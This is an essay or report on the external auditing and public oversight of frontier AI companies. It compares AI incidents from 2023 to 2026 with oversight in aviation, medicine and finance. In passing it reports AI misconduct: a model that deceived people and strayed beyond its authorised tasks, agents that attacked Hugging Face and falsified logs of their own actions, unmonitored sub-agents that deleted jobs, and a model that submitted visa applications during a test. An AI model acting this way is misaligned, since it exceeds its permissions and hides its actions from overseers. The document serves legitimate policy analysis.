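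Also in May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the terms. Within days OpenAI began to release former employees from the promise, and it said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

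In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns with the public. Much of what outsiders know about Grok's images and the Superalignment team comes from former employees. If a company silences them, a problem it knew about but didn't act on can look like one it never detected, or can stay hidden. The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 raised the same worry about people who still worked there.

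An auditor who read the standard exit contract would have found the terms immediately. Few proposals for AI audits mention exit contracts, because these contracts aren't about models.

### Two releases that companies held back

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

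The episode went as defenders of internal iteration hope. The company's own tests found the problem before the public could use the model, and managers accepted a delay at a time of intense competition. In the GPT-4o case OpenAI had promised to let bad behaviour block a release, and here it did. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack and less than three weeks after Senator Blumenthal's letter. A company that expects questions from senators may be more careful, so the episode can't show how OpenAI's tests would work without outside pressure. An auditor would also want to know whether GPT-6.2 passed the same tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

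In April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations after its tests found a large jump in hacking ability. These organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI, a research group, later confirmed part of this result in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra filters. Anthropic reported that internal and external testers had found these filters extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

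The security blog rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that hacking is not one of the four threats for which Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic followed that policy would not have objected to releasing Mythos Preview to everyone. The company's judgement was stricter than the policy, which is an argument for leaving some decisions to people who know the model well.

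Despite the restriction, the contractors with the access key could use Mythos Preview without the biological weapons filters for about two weeks. Anthropic also had to correct its published safety case for the model within three days. The change log of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that testers had attacked only one key part of the system that monitors the model.

### The cases compared

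| Case | Internal check | Who noticed first | How long it lasted | How fast the fix came | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Automated tests, expert testers, trial with users | OpenAI's testers, vaguely; then users | About 5 days | Partial fix in 3 days, old version back in about 5 | Users, then OpenAI |
| Grok's posts | Promised review of changes to instructions | xAI and users, the next morning | 16 hours | Same day | Users, then xAI |
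| Grok's images | Small safety teams at X and xAI | Safety staff, before the launch | Known since spring 2025; worst from 31 December to 8 January | First limits on 8 January; still incomplete months later | Users, researchers and press |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Approval by legal, policy, engineering and ethics staff | Reuters | Not public | Within about two weeks of Reuters' questions | Reuters |
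| Anthropic's missing filter | Filters, logs and a risk report | Anthropic | 11 months | April 2026, the month the gap closed | Anthropic, four months later |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | A public promise | The safety team | About 10 months | Never; OpenAI dissolved the team | Former staff and Fortune |
| OpenAI's exit terms | Executives' approval | Departing staff | At least a year | Within days of the first report | Vox |
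| GPT-6.1 Astra (held) | Alignment tests | OpenAI | Never released | Successor released in November | *The Wall Street Journal* and OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview (held) | Tests of hacking ability | Anthropic | Never generally released | Similar model with more filters after two months | Anthropic |

The company plainly failed to detect the problem in only two of the seven failures, Grok's posts and Anthropic's missing filter. In the other five, somebody at the company had seen the problem or approved its cause, although OpenAI's testers only suspected a problem with GPT-4o. Much of the debate about audits concerns how to find hidden dangers, such as the secret aims that researchers plant in models. But to catch the everyday failures in the table, an outsider would often have needed only to hear what the company's staff were saying.

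How quickly a company corrected a problem seems to depend more on what it had to give up than on how serious the harm was. Meta gave up nothing by deleting a sentence from its rules, and OpenAI gave up nothing by withdrawing a threat it said it had never carried out. Both made these changes within days or weeks of a press report. Restricting Grok's images lost xAI users, and honouring the computing pledge would have taken chips away from products. The first problem was partly remedied and the second not at all. Publicity may therefore be enough when a company loses little by correcting a mistake, while corrections that require a larger sacrifice need a regulator or a contract behind the auditor. Seven cases are too few to establish this, but it agrees with the inspection games, in which a company complies only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from not complying.

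### Successes and failures that nobody hears about

The seven failures in the table's nine rows don't show how often internal checks fail, because a flaw that a company catches and fixes before release rarely makes news. One such case is public only because Anthropic chose to include it in its August report. According to Mowshowitz, the company had prepared training data meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour, but a bug caused the training to reward the bad behaviour as well. Anthropic noticed, fixed the bug, and restarted the training from before the error. Outsiders can't tell how often companies catch flaws this way.

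Failures that nobody has found are also missing from these cases. The break-ins that Anthropic missed for months happened in a set of hacking tests in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Texas congressman Greg Casar asked the company again, in a follow-up letter, whether anyone there had seen unusual activity before 23 July, because its first reply had not answered the question. In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by accident. If that agent had done something less destructive, the company might still not know. Anthropic wrote that finding the missing filter made it think it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

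Outsiders can learn little from the publicly known cases about how well a company's internal checks work. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies' models each have 100 serious flaws. The first company's checks catch 80, the public discovers 12 and nobody finds the other 8. The second company's checks catch only 40, the public again discovers 12, and 48 remain hidden. If each company publicises two of the flaws it caught, outsiders see 12 failures and 2 successes at both, although the first company's checks caught twice as many flaws.

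The public record also overrepresents visible harms. Grok posted its images on a social network, where researchers could download and count them, but users of its app and website could make sexual images in private, and nobody has a comparable count of those. Someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack, or who stole a model's weights, would have good reason to hide it. The table is therefore better evidence about offensive and embarrassing output than about the catastrophic risks that worry many supporters of audits.

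Official databases have the same bias if they draw on the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs an AI incident monitor. The monitor's entry on Grok, *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), is an AI-generated summary and classification of a press article. Such a record would miss a failure that no journalist wrote about.

Companies that are open about their safety problems look worse, so ranking companies by known incidents would penalize the ones that disclose them. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguards. Much of the detail about GPT-4o likewise comes from OpenAI, while Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told PBS that she could not see what Grok's internal safety systems were (*Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake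 images*).

Even a frank report leaves things out. Before publishing the report in August, Anthropic let its model Mythos 5 search internal messages and documents for anything the draft had misrepresented or omitted. After 24 minutes, the model judged the section it reviewed largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about how well its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published anyway. Readers know that this incident exists, unlike most incidents, but they don't know enough about it to add it to the table.

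Case reports can show that a kind of failure happens and how it happens. They can't show how often internal checks work, because that requires counting both the flaws a company caught and the ones it missed. An auditor with access to internal records could do part of that count by sampling past releases and listing every serious problem staff raised, what managers decided, and what happened afterwards. The list would also distinguish failures to detect problems from failures to act on them, without relying on employees to resign and talk to the press.

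## The record of aviation, medicine and finance

Outsiders can't yet make such a list for AI companies, but other industries have had outside checks for decades, and their failures have left long public records. Aircraft makers certify much of their own work on a regulator's behalf. Drug makers must wait for a regulator's decision. Listed companies choose and pay their auditors. Large banks have government supervisors in their offices.

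How well these records apply to AI depends on several features of each industry.

| | Agreed standards | Pace of change | Measurable harm | Number of firms | Who can stop a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Detailed design rules | Years per model | Crashes are public | Two dominant makers | Regulator |
| New medicines | Clinical trials | Years per drug | Partly; some side effects appear late | Many | Regulator |
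| Company accounts | Accounting rules | Yearly accounts | Partly; fraud can stay hidden | Thousands of clients, few large auditors | Auditor can refuse to approve the accounts |
| Banks | Capital and lending rules | Mostly slow | Losses, often discovered late | Thousands | Supervisor |
| Frontier AI | Few | A major release about every 110 days | Visible failures only | A handful | Mostly the company |

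### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency delegates part of this work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues.

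The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

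Some people at Boeing had known about the danger for years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing decided to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, because calling it new would have meant more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives agreed to this.

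In 2016 a representative asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received false sensor data. Both happened in the crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

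Somebody inside Boeing had seen the problem, as in most of the AI failures from 2023 to 2026. Boeing's internal check had official status, but this did not help because the people doing it depended on Boeing for their careers. Some of what Boeing did was legal, though. For example, it had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the 10-second test. An inspector can easily miss a danger if the company doesn't have to disclose what it knows.

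There had also been a warning on the Lion Air aircraft. MCAS had activated on the previous day's flight, and an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to disable it. The captain reported some of the warnings but not how the crew had regained control, so the next crew did not know. OpenAI lost the benefit of its early warnings about the agents' message board in a similar way.

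The FAA failed too. Its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, and in a draft survey 49% of the agency's safety staff who responded did not expect it to address safety concerns. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Regulators with no close relationship to Boeing acted sooner, which is an argument for having more than one outside check.

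Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator before the aircraft returned to service. A 2020 law limited manufacturers' power to certify safety-critical systems themselves and strengthened whistleblower protection.

Two crashes can't show that delegation makes flying more dangerous on average. Brundage and colleagues call the safety record of scheduled airlines in rich countries exceptional, and the industry built that record while manufacturers did part of the certification work. According to Good Morning America, the head of the FAA, Stephen Dickson, rejected the claim that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, described the aircraft as "compliant and not safe".

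The comparison between aviation and AI is strongest on who decides whether a change is big enough to review. Boeing avoided closer scrutiny by presenting MCAS as part of an existing system. OpenAI's GPT-4o update could have escaped an audit for the same reason, since it changed an existing model. Both industries also have a few companies competing closely, which makes it hard for a regulator to find experts who don't depend on one of them.

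The comparison with aviation is weaker on pace and evidence. The FAA had years to examine the MAX, much longer than the gap between AI releases. Investigators could compare two similar crashes and trace both to the same software. A model that helps someone plan an attack may leave no such evidence, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their own actions. Regulators could also ground every MAX, but nobody can recall a stolen model. AI companies therefore have more reason than Boeing to find problems before release, but outsiders have no detailed design rules to check them against.

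### Drug reviews against the clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a new medicine. The company runs the clinical trials, and the agency's staff review the results. Since 1992 drug makers have paid the agency fees, and in return it has promised faster reviews with set deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months. Fees covered about half of the $680 million it planned to spend that year on reviewing new drugs.

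These deadlines gave researchers a way to study haste, because a reviewer short of time may approve a drug with questions still open. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Safety problems later led to a market withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label, for 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

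The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had also missed many, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

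The percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 did not belong there, the gap would shrink to about 10% versus 5%, which could plausibly be due to chance. The agency also did not choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. Drugs with worrying trial results may take longer to review and also cause more harm later, even if nobody rushes the review.

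A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that decisions cluster just before deadlines and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this work contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. Using cleaned data and accounting for more of these explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Their objection is serious, although at least one of them, Nardinelli, was an economist at the FDA, the agency under criticism. There is good evidence that deadlines change when reviewers decide, but much weaker evidence that they make the decisions worse.

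Slow reviews can also harm patients, who go without useful drugs while they wait. The economists Philipson and Sun report that faster reviews under the fee system gave patients and drug companies a net benefit of $18–31 billion. They put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion, so even their lowest estimate of the benefit is higher than their highest estimate of the cost.

The size of the difference depends on how much a year of life is worth. Both cost figures correspond to roughly 55,000 lost years of life, valued at either $100,000 or $300,000 each. The gain is equivalent to 180,000–310,000 years of life at the lower value, several times the loss, but only 60,000–103,000 at the higher value. These numbers are not a count of lives saved, because the gain also includes company profits. The cost is an upper limit that assumes the worst about drugs that later left the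 market for safety reasons.

Carpenter could be right that reviewers make mistakes when a deadline forces a decision, even if reviews were too slow on average and speeding them up did more good than harm overall. The faster reviews also came with money for more reviewers. AI companies that complain about slow evaluators could likewise pay for larger evaluation teams, though the money would have to go through a fund they don't control.

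These studies are about how quickly an independent reviewer should work, and in all of them the reviewer kept the power to refuse. None compares the FDA with drug makers that approve their own products, so they offer little support for internal iteration without an outside check. They do support a narrower point made by defenders of speed, that delay harms people who are easy to overlook. In the formula that weighs an audit's benefits against its delay, they would increase the harm assigned to each week of waiting.

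No one has a comparable estimate of what people lose when an AI model is released a month late. A drug reviewer knows which disease the drug treats, roughly how many people have it and how well the drug worked in trials. The benefits of a general-purpose model are spread over many uses, and most users already have the previous model. A patient who takes a new drug may gain or suffer from it, but an AI model can also harm people who have never used it, such as victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

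A drug also stays the same after approval, so evidence about it accumulates for years. A 10-month review would span nearly three major AI releases. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. AI evaluators who must finish before a launch face the kind of deadline pressure that Carpenter studied, but they lack a drug reviewer's power to ask for more trials.

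Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) point out in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the agency demands strict evidence about drugs, but nobody had an agreed method for judging the agency itself. The founders of an AI regulator could avoid this problem by deciding at the start which data would show whether its reviews were worth the delay.

### Auditors whom the client pays

The American energy company Enron hid large debts from investors until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. By being strict, Andersen would have risked losing both fees, about twice what the audit was worth. It could also have been auditing work that it had helped to design.

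The German payments company Wirecard failed in a similar way in June 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* had published doubts about the company, and in 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against some of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard's board then hired a second auditor, KPMG, to examine the allegations. After about six months, KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to confirm important parts of the accounts.

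In both cases the client had chosen and paid the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the trial there. The Wirecard case also shows that a regulator can protect a company from its critics, and that a new auditor with a specific question may quickly find what the regular one missed.

After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the consulting that auditors could do for their audit clients, but clients still choose and pay their auditors. It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The board's inspectors examine a selection of audits at the largest firms every year and at smaller ones at least every three years.

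Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied whether this made investors trust company accounts more. The new system reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, which auditor they used and when inspectors got to that auditor. This let the researchers separate the effect of inspection from other changes in the economy. Once a company's audits came under the new system, its share price responded more to news about its earnings, and investors traded more when it filed its annual report. Both changes suggest that investors took the figures more seriously.

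The inspectors' findings about individual auditors seem to matter too. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that, among listed companies selling new shares, clients of small auditors with poor inspection results had to offer a larger discount. The link was stronger for companies that fewer financial analysts followed, which makes sense if investors rely more on an auditor's reputation when they have little other information. But weaker companies may also choose weaker auditors, so the auditor may not cause the whole discount.

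These studies measure investors' trust in accounts, which could rise without the accounts becoming more accurate. But investors have money at stake, so their reaction is better evidence than an opinion poll would be. Brundage and colleagues also report that inspectors have repeatedly found auditors paying too little attention to detail and ticking boxes instead of looking for deeper problems.

Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to work to and can check a claim about cash by asking the bank. AI auditors lack such detailed rules, and they have no equivalent outside source to confirm that a model's risk of sabotage is "very low". Even with these advantages, financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI audits should either openly exclude some kinds of deception or be backed by unusually deep access and strong penalties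 for lying. Companies and journalists should not present audits at the two lower AI Assurance Levels as protection against a company determined to deceive its auditors.

An auditor of AI companies depends more on each one because there are so few. Andersen had many other clients and still had a strong reason to keep Enron happy. An evaluator that loses access to one frontier AI company may lose a quarter of its field. There are also too few AI companies for studies like that of Gipper and colleagues, which need many companies that come under inspection at different times.

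A body that inspects AI auditors could still be useful without such statistics. Brundage and colleagues recommend one modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it could read the auditors' full files, it could also check conclusions that the public has to take on trust, such as those METR drew from evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf objected that the evaluators lack the supervisors' powers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story, describes these powers, citing Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. At the largest banks, government examiners work on site and can look at internal systems and talk to staff. They can limit a bank's growth, order it to stop a line of business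 or force it to change its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it.

The evaluators in Amodei's plan could not stop a company from training or releasing a model, which Hill considers a fundamental difference. If an AI company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore what they find, she thinks they look much like an internal compliance department, which a company could set up on its own.

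This is a little too harsh on the arrangement METR began in October, because a compliance department has no right to publish its analysis against the company's wishes. Bank examiners don't normally have that right either. Their reports are confidential under US law, and examiners rely on orders instead of publicity. An embedded AI evaluator, by contrast, has some freedom to inform the public but no authority to make the company act, and publicity alone may not stop a profitable release.

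Albert Ziegler, who heads AI at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, thinks evaluators without a veto can still get a company to make an informed decision by documenting risks its developers missed. He has not seen the combination of stealth and unprecedented ability that people fear most, but he warns that a serious danger might appear only under a set of conditions that no evaluator had tried.

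Supervisors do not always use their legal power well. Hill acknowledges that they have not prevented major bank failures and that critics often accuse them of getting too close to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems and had the authority to demand fixes, but they acted too slowly. Constant supervision is also expensive, which Hill notes can favour large companies over smaller competitors. Critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting regulation partly for this reason.

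Bank supervisors have not settled how to oversee banks' use of AI. In April 2026 the three federal banking regulators updated their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their computer models. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance left out generative AI and AI agents and set no enforceable standards. The Daily Record (2026) cites three sources who said AI was moving much faster than regulators normally learn and write rules, so formal guidance could soon be out of date. They expected regulators to rely on broad principles for now. Broad principles suit supervisors who work on site, since they can apply them to a new product without waiting for a new rule. But such principles also leave much to the supervisors' judgement, which a company can dispute more easily than a finding that it broke a specific rule.

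Another model from finance would give outside checks some of the power they lack. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Finra is a private body that most American brokerage firms have to join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, while a government agency oversees its work. Finra has thousands of members, so it can expel one without much effect on its own budget or the market. An AI version would have only a handful of large members, each supplying much of its money and expertise. Even with the legal power to block a model, it could find that power very hard to use against one of them.

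## Public and democratic oversight of AI companies

Expert auditors need someone else's authority to force a company to open its files, pay a fine or stop a release, and they have no standing to decide how much risk the public should bear. Governments can provide that authority and make that decision, but at the end of 2026 they mostly rely on pledges from companies and laws that require disclosure.

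### The rules in force and the rules proposed

| Rule | Who must be checked | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | The six companies that signed | An internal team, an outside auditor the company hires, and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | The company; outside evaluators in most cases, under the code; the EU's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the EU can restrict or recall a model |
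| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with annual revenue above $500 million | The company, which reports incidents to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The company, which reports to a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
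| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers of the most advanced models | The US Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day, and no release |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

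The accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan, the companies then agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the first board review by the same day, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore hire the auditors up to a month before setting the standards the auditors are supposed to check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

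The accord also does not specify who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define independence or address conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Gujarat had rules on auditors' qualifications and repeat business before the trial there, and its audits were still unreliable.

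An executive order of 2 June, also voluntary, encourages developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Major releases are about 110 days apart, so 30 days is 27% of the usual interval and 90 days would have been 82%. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). That fits its opening section, in which Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

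The administration took a firmer tone in October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their systems. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and this prompted the directive. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning doesn't specify the consequences of ignoring it, though companies may well take it seriously.

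The European Union has much stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

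Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small enough that, by the logic of the inspection game, a company might profit from breaking the rule and paying the fine. The European law applies to models that companies place on the EU market, but it is less clear how far it covers models they use only internally.

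California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Their release reports must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but developers don't have to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. The law provides for company-designed practices more clearly than for public verification. The state learns mostly what companies report to it, and outsiders learn less because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

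California has also used its ordinary legal powers over the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

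OpenAI may win the case. The lawsuit came about four months after the attack, which is too slow to prevent a second one, though quick for a state prosecutor. OpenAI negotiated the scope of METR and Redwood Research's inquiry and could have ignored Senator Blumenthal's letter, but a court can order it to answer a subpoena. Bonta's staff can ask whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June, which the outside researchers had agreed not to examine.

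New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois goes further than both by requiring annual audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, defends the emphasis on disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that some Californian lawmakers have proposed going beyond disclosure by stationing independent auditors inside the companies. A White House proposal, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, but Congress had not enacted it by July.

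The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Blumenthal's office cited in its letter to OpenAI, would do the most to change who checks AI models. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. The Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, would test advanced models, and companies would have to hand over code, training data or weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, or at least $110 million over a typical interval between releases. Companies would not have to pass the tests, but the department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

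### Who controls the government's own testers

A public tester has no reason to please the company it tests, but it may have reasons to please the politicians it works for. Those politicians may want the country's AI companies to succeed or may prefer not to publish bad news about them.

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre is a recent example. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC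 News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former government officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told the AP that the centre might change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. There is little evidence for either view yet, and no public evidence that the White House has altered a test result. Government testers elsewhere also answer to ministers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is part of a government department.

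CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which is more worrying. Members of Congress began asking why in August. If the centre still published its methods and results, outside researchers could repeat some of the tests and notice if a finding had become milder. Without publication, outsiders can't tell whether the centre is honest or compliant. The federal framework for reviewing models before release is also confidential. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). When a government tests models in secret and tells only the developer, governance is still closed to the public, even though more people are involved.

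The centre also lacks stable leadership and funding. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If five companies each release a major model every 110 days, and the centre spends money on nothing else, it has about $600,000 per release. That is the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the lowest grade of audit. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding.

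### What people tell pollsters

Most people want someone other than the companies to check AI, and they say they would accept slower progress in return. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. It found that 80% thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if it meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if it meant fewer such rules. When asked who should run safety tests, with more than one answer allowed, 72% chose independent experts and 48% chose the government. Eric Schmidt, who founded the think tank, has argued that nobody in government could regulate AI properly, so it seems unlikely that the sponsor was seeking these results.

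The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower development, got a similar answer when it asked 2,000 American adults a more dramatic question in the autumn of 2025. 64% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or at least not until it is proven safe and controllable. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024 and found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

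These answers do not mean that people trust the government. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. People who distrust both have an obvious reason to choose "independent experts", but the phrase does not specify who would pay those experts or what they could do with their findings.

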